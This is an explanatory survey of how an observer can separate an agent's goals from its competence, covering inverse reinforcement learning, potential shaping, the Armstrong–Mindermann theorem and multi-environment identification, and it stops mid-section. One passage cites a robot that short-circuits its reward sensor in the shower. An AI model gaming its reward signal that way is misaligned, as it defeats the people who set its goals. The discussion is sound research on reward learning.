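# What extra information lets an observer separate an agent's goals from its competence

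## Goals, competence and what it means to identify them

An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants and on how well it plans and carries out the steps to get it. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. An observer who sees only the behaviour must infer both goals and competence from it, and many combinations of the two usually fit equally well. Economists study this problem as dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists study it as inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have converged on similar mathematics despite their separate origins.

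*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects the work to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student may not have cared much about the deadline. More likely, the student badly wanted to be on time but fell for the planning fallacy, the common habit of underestimating how long a task will take. The dates fit a perverse explanation equally well, that the student overestimated the work and was hoping to finish even later. Few people would take that seriously, but they reject it because of what they already believe about students, not because of the dates. A supervisor who wants to help needs to know which explanation is right, because they should draw up a schedule with a student who plans badly but leave an indifferent one alone.

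### Environment, policy, reward and planner

An environment consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. States are the situations the agent can be in, actions are what it can do there, and a transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For the student, a state might be the number of days left and pages written, the actions might be writing and resting, and the transition probabilities would include the chance that a day of writing produces a finished page.

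A policy specifies, for every state, what the agent does or the probability of each action. It covers states the agent never reaches, so it includes things that no diary of the month could, such as what the student would have done after losing the first ten pages.

The reward function, R, represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to how much the agent wants each action in each state. Since most actions matter for what they lead to, a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 one step ahead and 8.1 two steps ahead. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the agent can expect afterwards.

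In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains "all the rationality, irrationality, and biases" of the agent. Their definition assumes one fixed environment. Shah and colleagues make the environment a second input, so the same planner can work in many environments. The student's false belief about how fast the writing would go is part of the planner, while the true speed is part of the environment. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a planner-reward pair, and the observer has to find the right pair among all those that fit.

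A common choice of planner is the softmax agent, which takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β is its sharpness. When β is positive, the agent picks better actions more often but does not always pick the best, though it almost always does when β is large. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and at a negative β it favours worse actions.

### An agent at a fork

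Suppose an agent comes to the same fork in a road again and again, and nothing later depends on which way it goes, so that the value of each branch is just its immediate reward. The agent goes left 73% of the time. The odds of left against right are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. For a softmax agent these log-odds have a simple form:

log( P(left) / P(right) ) = β × ( R(left) − R(right) )

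The observation therefore supplies one equation, sharpness times reward difference = 1, and there are two unknowns in it.

| Sharpness β | R(left) − R(right) | Product | The agent on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Prefers left, and takes the worse branch 27% of the time |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Prefers left by twice as much, with half the sharpness |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Prefers right, and takes the worse branch 73% of the time |

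All three pairs predict 73% exactly. A well-meaning person who blocks the right-hand branch helps an agent with the pair (1, 1) or (0.5, 2), but makes things worse for one with the pair (−1, −1).

For one agent at one fork, moving from (1, 1) to (0.5, 2) only changes the units of reward. The difference matters once the observer compares agents. Suppose a second agent goes left 88% of the time, so its log-odds are 2. It may care twice as much about the left branch as the first agent, choose twice as sharply, or some of each. This ambiguity is well known in econometrics. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose note that in a logit model, the economists' version of softmax choice, the data yield only the product of a scale (the counterpart of sharpness) and the strength of a person's tastes. They argue that attempts to separate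 random differences in the two with more elaborate models have been misguided, because any better fit comes from the more flexible statistical distributions in those models. They also define scale as positive, which excludes the pair (−1, −1) before any data are seen.

The agent turns right 27% of the time, and even calling those turns mistakes is an interpretation. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent always chooses optimally, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, such as mud on the left-hand path one morning. Some machine-learning methods treat the same randomness as error. Both accounts give the same probabilities at a single fork, so β measures competence only if the randomness is error.

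### What "identifiable" means

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability as a relation between a class of models, what the observer would see under each model, and the quantity the observer wants to know. The quantity is identifiable if every model that matches the observations gives it the same value. If not, Basse and Bojinov call the set of values these models give it the identification region. When the quantity is a reward function, this region is the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions compatible with the data and the assumptions.

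So whether the agent's preference at the fork is identifiable depends on which planners are possible. If β is fixed at 1, the observer can infer from the 73% that the reward difference is 1. If β can be any positive number, so can the difference. The observer can then identify its sign, and so be sure that the agent prefers left, but not its size. If β can also be negative, the observer can't identify the sign either and knows only that the difference is not zero, because an indifferent softmax agent would go left half the time.

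Watching more trips does not help. After 100 trips the observer knows the true percentage to within about 4 points (one standard error), and after a million to within about 0.04, but the pairs in the table still fit as well as they did before. As Basse and Bojinov recall, the economist Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, insisted on separating the problem of variability in finite samples from the limits on what anyone can infer "even from an infinite number of observations."

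Identification is rarely complete, so data are usually said to determine something "up to" certain changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this precisely. Data determine a reward function R up to a set of changes if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when one of those changes turns one function into the other. At the fork with β = 1, rewards of 1 for left and 0 for right lead to 73% left turns. Rewards of 6 and 5, or 101 and 100, also lead to 73%, but rewards of 2 and 0 lead to 88%. The data therefore determine the rewards up to adding the same constant to both.

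Whether a remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward function. The missing constant makes no difference when choosing a branch on the agent's behalf, but it matters a good deal when judging whether the agent would rather have stayed at home.

Some randomness in an agent's choices helps an observer infer its goals. An agent that always takes the better branch reveals only which branch is better, while a softmax agent with a known β also reveals how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that when people compare two courses of action, noisy comparisons can carry more information about rewards than noiseless ones. They warn that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

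### Three kinds of ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ways an optimal agent's behaviour can fail to determine its reward function into two categories, representational and experimental.

Representational ambiguity concerns the scale of the reward and any constant added to it. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same best policy as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment, so no experiment on an optimal agent can tell them apart. Amin and Singh see no loss in this, since it should not matter to the agent whether its reward is in dollars or cents. However, the constant is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long a task lasts, because otherwise a bonus for every step gives it a reason to prolong the task. And for a softmax agent, as in the fork example, a change in the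 reward's scale can look the same as a change in competence.

Experimental ambiguity remains when the observer has seen too few environments. The most important example is potential shaping, which Amin and Singh do not discuss. It moves reward between the present and the future without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only kinds of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy are potential shaping, positive rescaling and the addition of a constant.

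A two-step version of the student example, with γ = 0.9, illustrates this. The student first chooses whether to write the paper or rest. Resting is worth 0 and ends the example. A student who has written the paper then either submits it or leaves it in a drawer. One reward function gives 0 for writing, 10 for submitting and 0 for leaving the paper in the drawer. Another gives 9, 0 and −10 for the same actions. Writing and then submitting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the second. Writing and then leaving the paper in the drawer is worth 0 under both (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 under the second). Once the paper is written, submitting it is worth 10 more than leaving it in the drawer under either function. The two reward functions therefore lead to the same choices, although the first describes a student who writes in order to submit and the second describes one who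 likes writing.

A change of environment can reveal the difference. If the journal closes, so that nothing follows the writing, the student who wrote in order to submit no longer has a reason to write, while the other still gains 9 from it. This works because reward in the example depends only on the state and the action. If reward can also depend on the next state, a shaped version can lead to the same optimal behaviour as the original under any transition probabilities.

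An observer who knows a softmax agent's complete policy and its positive sharpness can identify the agent's reward function up to potential shaping. This follows from a theorem of Skalse and colleagues, provided that rewards depend only on the state and action. Knowing the sharpness fixes the scale of the rewards, and knowing that it is positive fixes their sign.

The ambiguity between planner and reward appears once the observer stops assuming that kind of knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann added it to Amin and Singh's two categories as the kind that comes from suboptimal agents. They consider it worse because watching the agent in many environments does not necessarily remove it. In the pair (−1, −1), for example, the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want and reliably picks the worse option, so at every choice it behaves exactly like an agent with ordinary wants and ordinary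 competence. This sign flip is only one case. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, with no restriction on the planner, any reward function is compatible with any policy.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has nothing more to learn about the person's behaviour but still cannot tell which entries in the table are mistakes. A more accurate model of the person would not help, because even a perfectly accurate one reproduces the mistakes too. The observer needs a model of the errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

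Such a model needs auxiliary information, meaning any data or assumption beyond the agent's policy in the situations first observed. Examples are a second environment, a task with a known goal, the time the agent takes to decide, and what it says about itself. For each kind, one can ask which ambiguities it removes, what it assumes to do so, and how an observer would notice that the assumption is false. The last question is the easiest to skip. Assuming a positive β at the fork removes the sign flip, but the model would still fit the 73% perfectly if the assumption were wrong.

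## What behaviour alone leaves open

The fork example allowed only softmax planners, and the observer still could not tell whether the agent preferred left or right. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that restriction. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so would learn nothing from further watching, but assumes nothing about the planner. They prove that such an observer cannot rule out any goal. They also argue that preferring simple explanations would not help, though this argument rests partly on a conjecture.

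### Any goal fits any behaviour

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

Suppose the agent at the fork gets a reward of 1 for going right and −1 for going left. A planner that sends it left on 73% of trips, regardless of the rewards, would still produce the observed behaviour. It would produce the same behaviour in an agent that prefers left or in one that has no preference. Without the softmax assumption, the observer can no longer rule out even indifference.

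The theorem also implies that any planner that would produce π from at least one reward function remains possible. The behaviour rules out only planners that could never produce it, such as one that always turns right.

Excluding planners that ignore their input, on the grounds that they are not really planners, changes very little. Another planner could return π for every reward function except one, and return a different policy for that one. This planner responds to its input but still leaves almost every goal possible. To exclude all planners of this sort, the observer has to specify what a planner may look like, which is already an assumption about competence.

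An observer who reasons with probabilities runs into the same gap. The probability of the policy given a reward function is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is the probability the observer gives to each planner before seeing any behaviour, and the sum can't be computed without it. Fixing β at 1 at the fork puts all of P(p) on a single planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is without a further assumption.

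### What a wrong guess can cost

Someone who only wants to predict or imitate the agent can ignore the problem, since every compatible pair gives the same policy. A reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) remarked that people usually use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate an agent that already performs well. The ambiguity matters when someone uses the inferred goal to get better results for the agent than it gets on its own.

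The standard measure of the damage is regret, the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy followed, both under the true reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret for a robot that learns from a reward signal that may be corrupted. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the bound to inferred goals. A planner turns goals into behaviour much as the corruption turns true rewards into observed ones, and the observer sees only the result.

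If every reward function and every corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each reward function R, with rewards between 0 and 1, with its mirror image, 1 − R. A matching change in the corruption gives the robot the same observations in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects G under R over t steps, it collects t − G under 1 − R. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect under R. The robot's regret is then M − G under R and G − m under 1 − R. These add up to M − m, which is the worst policy's regret under R, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

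- Under R, the regret is M − G.
- Under the mirror image, the most that any policy could collect is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of M − m. If R is the reward function for which M − m is largest, then M − m is also the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

Suppose a helper chooses the branch at the fork for the agent on 100 trips, without knowing which branch the agent prefers. The agent gets 1 point from the branch it prefers and −1 from the other. Compared with always taking the preferred branch, always choosing left loses nothing if the agent prefers left and 200 points if it prefers right. Copying the agent's own mix of 73 lefts and 27 rights loses 54 or 146 points. Tossing a coin loses 100 points on average in both cases, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case average loss. A helper who always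 acts on an inferred goal can therefore lose the agent 200 points if the inference is wrong.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the limit to any sufficiently rich set of reward functions, so it can hold even when some reward functions are ruled out. The paper's smallest example has two states and an agent that values being in exactly one of them. If nobody knows which one, the best strategy in the worst case is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

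All this concerns the worst case. A supervisor who is 99% sure that the student wanted to finish the paper has good reason to help. Similarly, a helper who is 99% sure about the left branch expects to lose only 2 over the 100 trips by always choosing it. Such confidence may be justified, but the theorem shows that it cannot have come from behaviour alone.

### Three pairs that explain nothing

Armstrong and Mindermann next construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy perfectly. Their formal setting allows only deterministic policies, but these can imitate random ones if the state includes a source of apparent randomness. For the fork, suppose each trip comes with a number from 1 to 100, and the agent goes left on 1 to 73 and right on the rest.

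The indifferent planner follows this rule whatever the reward function is, so it can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it follows the rule if the reward function gives 1 for the action the rule picks in each state and 0 for any other action. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it follows the rule if its reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's.

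| Pair | Rewards on trip 40 (left, right) | Rewards on trip 90 (left, right) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Left up to 73, right above |
| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Higher reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lower reward |

All three accounts predict that the agent goes left on trip 40 and right on trip 90, and they match its choices on the other 98 trips. In the first account, the agent wants nothing and acts out of habit. In the second, it wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. In the third, it hates everything it does and gets every choice wrong.

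None of them is useful to a helper. Under the zero reward, all branches are equally good. Under the reward for following the policy, the helper should leave the agent to carry on as before, and under the anti-greedy pair, it should have the agent do the opposite on every trip. They also don't show which trips were mistakes, because each assigns the agent the same regret at every step, 0 for the first two and 1 for the third. An account that a person would find sensible, such as a preference for left combined with occasional inattention, would identify particular trips as mistakes.

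### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

No-free-lunch theorems like this one usually stop being an obstacle once the observer prefers simple hypotheses. The degenerate pairs seem like contrivances that Occam's razor should rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

A program that outputs any pair (p, R) compatible with the policy π needs only one more instruction to output π, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. K(π) is therefore at most slightly larger than K(p, R), so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Conversely, a program that outputs π needs only a short addition to output a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the addition defines a planner that follows π whatever the reward function, and sets the reward to zero. For the greedy planner,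 it defines a reward of 1 for the actions π chooses and 0 for all others, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the policy.

Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each addition takes 100 bits. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits, and the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,100, so the indifferent pair is within 200 bits of the minimum.

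The indifferent planner can contain the shortest program for the policy, however that program works, so it doesn't need an enormous list of what the person does in every situation. If the shortest way to generate the student's behaviour is to simulate someone who wants to submit a paper and underestimates the work, the indifferent planner can run that simulation without treating the goal in it as the student's.

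The sign flip also adds little complexity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Giving −R to −p reverses the sign twice, so it produces the same behaviour as giving R to p. Two short instructions are therefore enough to turn a sensible account of a person into one in which the person wants the exact opposite, or to turn it back.

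### How much the result depends on the language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference in complexity has a fixed limit, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that limit can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and all other pairs take millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by definition. They call a language c-reasonable if the operations that build the degenerate pairs and the sign flip never add more than c to the length of a program. The result about the degenerate pairs follows almost immediately from this definition.

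The definition is plausible because taking a maximum or reversing a sign needs only a few lines in any ordinary language. Choosing a language with human psychology built in would shorten the sensible pair, but it wouldn't help, because the degenerate pairs can be at most c longer than any compatible pair and so would shrink too.

The size of c is a weaker point. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. A gap of 200 bits is tiny relative to a million-bit program, but it still makes the longer hypothesis overwhelmingly less probable. A NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the submitted version, saying that the constant could be large, that the number of pairs at least as simple as the degenerate ones could grow exponentially with it, and that the paper gave no upper bound. The proofs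 limit how strongly Occam's razor can count against the degenerate pairs, but they don't show that it is neutral.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time, one that adds it to the length of the program and another that adds only its logarithm. Neither measure rules out the indifferent pair, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner can take longer, because to find the best action it has to work out the reward of every available action, running the policy again each time. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the planner can read the source code of the reward function. It can then detect that the code merely wraps the policy, and run the policy only once. Even without this assumption, the increase is small under the logarithmic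 measure, since running the policy twice at a fork with two branches adds only one bit.

Other repairs fail for simpler reasons. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but still allow a mixture, such as an agent that acts out of habit on even-numbered trips and greedily on odd-numbered ones.

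### The conjecture

So far, the sensible pair could still be the simplest, with the degenerate pairs only slightly more complex. To complete their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the simplest pair. They conjecture that it is, and call their arguments for this mostly qualitative.

They argue first that a sensible account of a person contains a lot of detail about biases. In experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full planner has to specify how strong this anchoring effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judging other people's mistakes and recognising faces both feel easy, but they are hard to write down as programs.

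They also argue that these details go beyond what the policy contains, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational in it. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky argued with their subjects about a well-known puzzle of choice under risk, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. Choosing one sensible pair would then mean adding information about whoever is judging. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple recipe that separates goals from errors, without finding one.

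Armstrong later summarised this argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, claiming that human biases and preferences together contain more information than the full human policy, so nobody can extract them from the policy alone.

### Does the argument prove too much?

A defender of Occam's razor can accept all the proofs and still reject the conjecture, most forcefully by comparing psychology with physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, much as the observer explains a policy by a planner and a reward function. Physics has degenerate explanations too. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the laws could simply specify the recorded history, or the initial conditions could contain the entire history and the laws could add nothing. Both explanations are easy to build from the shortest program for the history, so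 they too are close to the minimum complexity. The true laws are complicated, and physicists are still working them out, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

The comparison exposes a weakness in each argument for the conjecture. The sensible pair's complexity matters only if it exceeds that of the shortest program for the behaviour, which must also be very complex for a human. The long search for a recipe shows that the problem is hard, but physics is hard too. As for the information argument, any program that generates a policy specifies more than the policy, because it also specifies one of many methods for generating it. This need not make the program longer than the shortest one, which also specifies a method.

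Armstrong argues in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that the difference between two reward functions can matter even when they predict identical behaviour, because they can call for opposite actions from a helper. He contrasts this with physical theories that make identical predictions, where it makes no practical difference which is true because either will do for predicting.

This answer is good but incomplete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and a law that just states the recorded history predicts that same history under any conditions. More importantly, physicists can set up new initial conditions and check whether the same laws still hold, but nobody can change a person's reward function while keeping their planner fixed and observe the resulting behaviour. The nearest substitute is to observe people on tasks whose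 rewards are already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes.

The disagreement about information can be stated in terms of a table B that lists how much the agent loses through its errors in each state. A sensible pair determines both π and B, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs both. If specifying B takes much information beyond the shortest program for π, the conjecture is true. If that program already works by combining a goal with a biased planner, B takes little extra information and the sensible pair is close to the minimum length. No one has shown how to derive B from human behaviour by simple means. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but not strong evidence, because no one has found the shortest program for human behaviour either.

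The question is then partly about how minds are built, and here the defender's position looks weak. Christiano describes human decisions as produced by a messy collection of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If the brain is optimising anything in a principled sense, he thinks the most likely candidate is reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's goals. The most compact description of such a system may have many parts, and someone would still have to decide which count as goals and which as limitations.

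Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, it would be at most a few instructions shorter than its sign flip. Changing the programming language can shift lengths by at least that much, so which pair ranks first could depend on a choice that has nothing to do with the agent. It is also unclear why the shortest pair should be the correct one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and attributes the case for simplicity in machine learning to less computation and better predictions on new data. Better prediction gives no reason to prefer one pair here, because all the pairs predict the same policy.

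So the reply shows that Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove the claim in their paper's title, that Occam's razor is insufficient, but it gives little reason to think that the razor is sufficient. People routinely agree about what others want and where others go wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions not learned from observation.

### What a theory of mistakes would have to supply

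Christiano reached a similar position two years earlier, without a theorem. His imaginary observer lacked only a model of the person's errors, and he doubts that such a model is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Nor can a machine learn it in the usual way. A model of behaviour can be judged by its accuracy, but a model of errors has no such standard because behaviour contains no labels marking which parts are mistakes. Progress in cognitive science might help, but Christiano thinks it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

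He thinks some applications are possible despite the problem. In a narrow domain, people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, so an observer can infer where a driver wants to go despite a few wrong turns. He doubts that this would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences extend far beyond the situations where anyone has checked the error model.

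The difficulty remains even for an agent that makes no mistakes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine this case in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, that the observer can see the quantity the agent tries to maximise, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer still doesn't know the agent's internal model of why its actions have those effects.

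Bellot and colleagues' main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Both the system and the observer know how each treatment works out in ordinary patients. Then the system has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything seen so far but lead to different treatments for the new patients. Given the observer's data, the system's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

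In other cases the data do rule something out, and Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when this happens. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. If the system had often met patients with that blood pressure, its behaviour would have shown the observer more of what it had learned about them. An unexpected choice in a new environment can therefore reflect a belief that earlier behaviour never revealed, even when the observer knows the goal and the agent pursues it without error.

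## Watching the agent in several environments

A student who likes writing and one who writes in order to submit to a journal behave alike until the journal closes. More generally, the observer records the agent's policy in one environment, changes the transition probabilities or the discount factor while the goal stays fixed, records the new policy, and looks for reward functions that fit both policies. Researchers count the discount factor as part of the environment, even though it sounds like a trait of the agent, so "two environments" can also mean two agents who share a goal but differ in patience.

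The observer must also specify how the agent turns rewards into choices. Most of the results below assume a softmax agent with a known, positive sharpness.

### The rewards that fit one policy

When a softmax agent plans ahead, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E averages over the states the action may lead to, and V is the value of being in a state:

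V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ e^(β × Q(s, a))

The sum runs over the available actions, and V(s) is a little higher than the value of the best one. In the machine-learning version of the model, the difference comes from a bonus for keeping choices random. In the economists' version, it comes from the agent's freedom to respond to passing circumstances that the observer can't see.

The softmax rule sets log π(a | s) equal to β × (Q(s, a) − V(s)). Rearranging gives

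R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × E[V(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V can be any function of the state, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. If the observer picks arbitrary numbers for V, calculates R from the formula and then solves for the state values of an agent with that R, the result is the V they chose, and for γ below 1 it is the only solution.

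One number per state therefore remains undetermined. For example, a grid of 100 squares with four moves has 400 rewards, one for each move from each square. The four probabilities at each square must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, 100 too few to determine the rewards.

Now take two reward functions, R and R′, that fit the same policy with state values V and V′. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

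R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)], with Φ = V′ − V

This is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. The agent gains Φ(s) for being in a state and loses the discounted potential of the next state. Over a long run, all these terms cancel except the first, which depends only on where the agent started. Watching a softmax agent in one environment determines its reward function except for potential shaping, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for environments with infinitely many states and actions. Far more reward functions fit an agent that always takes the best action. As Cao and colleagues note, any reward function that is positive for the actions it takes and zero for all others would explain its behaviour.

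The missing numbers matter when the environment changes, but an observer can ignore them when comparing policies in the environment already observed. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the logarithm of the policy can itself serve as the reward function (this corresponds to V = 0) and that it gives the right difference in value between any two policies in that environment.

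### An agent with two states

Suppose an agent moves between two states. In each state, it can stay or switch, and both actions always work. It gets a reward of 1 for staying in state 1 and 0 for anything else, and its sharpness is 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, solving the equations for V gives about 2.46 for state 1 and 1.76 for state 2, a difference of 0.697. The log-odds of staying are then 1 + 0.5 × 0.697 = 1.348 in state 1 and −0.5 × 0.697 = −0.348 in state 2, so the agent stays 79.4% of the time in state 1 and 41.4% of the time in state 2.

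A potential of −2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 turns these rewards into a different set that fits equally well.

| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch from state 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Stay in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from state 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of staying in states 1 and 2, discount 0.5 | 0.794, 0.414 | 0.794, 0.414 |
| Chance of staying in states 1 and 2, discount 0 | 0.731, 0.500 | 0.881, 0.269 |

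The original reward function rewards one agent for being in state 1, while the shaped one rewards another for arriving there and penalizes it for leaving. An observer can't tell the two agents apart when their discount factor is 0.5, but they behave differently when it is 0 and only immediate rewards count.

Economists often pick one reward function by assuming the reward of one action in every state. Assuming that switching has zero reward gives the original rewards, while assuming that staying has zero reward gives the shaped ones. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to carry an inferred reward into a new environment, and point out that this reward is defined only after such a choice. The last row of the table shows that the two assumptions lead to different predictions for an impatient agent.

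### Adding a second environment

Suppose the observer doesn't know the rewards but knows the agent's four probabilities of staying. These are 0.794 and 0.414 when the discount factor is 0.5, and 0.731 and 0.5 when it is 0.

1. At a discount factor of 0 the future drops out, so the log-odds are differences in reward. Staying in state 1 is worth log(0.731 / 0.269) = 1.00 more than switching. In state 2 the difference is log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.
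2. At a discount factor of 0.5 the log-odds of staying in state 1 are log(0.794 / 0.206) = 1.35. The extra 0.35 comes from the future, so V(1) − V(2) = 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70.
3. The formula for R, applied to staying in each state, then gives R(1, stay) − R(2, stay) = log(0.794 / 0.414) + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65 + 0.35 = 1.00.

Staying in state 1 is therefore worth 1 more than each of the other three actions, which are all worth the same, and only the constant remains unknown.

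The observer can also check the assumptions. The future gives the agent an equally strong reason to be in state 1 next, whichever state it is in now, so the log-odds of staying in state 2 should have fallen by the same 0.35. They fell by that amount, from 0 to log(0.414 / 0.586) = −0.35. If they had not, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that, if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", either no reward function fits both policies or the reward is identifiable up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. The condition fails if shaping a reward function with one non-constant potential in the first environment and another non-constant potential in the second can produce the same rewards.

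Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how an observer can calculate this. The formula for R must give the same reward in both environments, which yields one linear equation for each state and action. With n states, there are 2n unknowns, one value for each state in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this system, meaning the number of equations with independent left-hand sides, is 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns because the constant remains undetermined.

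The two-state example has four equations with the required rank of 3, which leaves one equation as a check. A grid of 100 squares with four moves has 400 equations and a required rank of 199, which leaves 201 checks. A larger environment can therefore expose false assumptions in many more ways. Rolland and colleagues tested such a grid in two environments, replacing the intended move with a random step 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The rank condition held, and they recovered the rewards up to a constant.

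They also recovered the rewards by changing only the discount factor, which requires a simpler condition. The actions must differ enough in where they lead. Formally, each action has a matrix of transition probabilities. Subtracting every other action's matrix from the first action's and stacking the results must give a matrix of rank n − 1. If every action led to the same next states with the same probabilities, the future would never affect the agent's choice, so changing the discount factor would reveal nothing.

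### A deadline as a second environment

An approaching deadline can substitute for a second agent with the same goal but different patience, which may be hard to find. Cao and colleagues, extending a result of Kim and colleagues, show that observing one agent in one environment can be enough if the agent acts for a known number of steps, its reward function stays the same, and the observer knows what the final state is worth.

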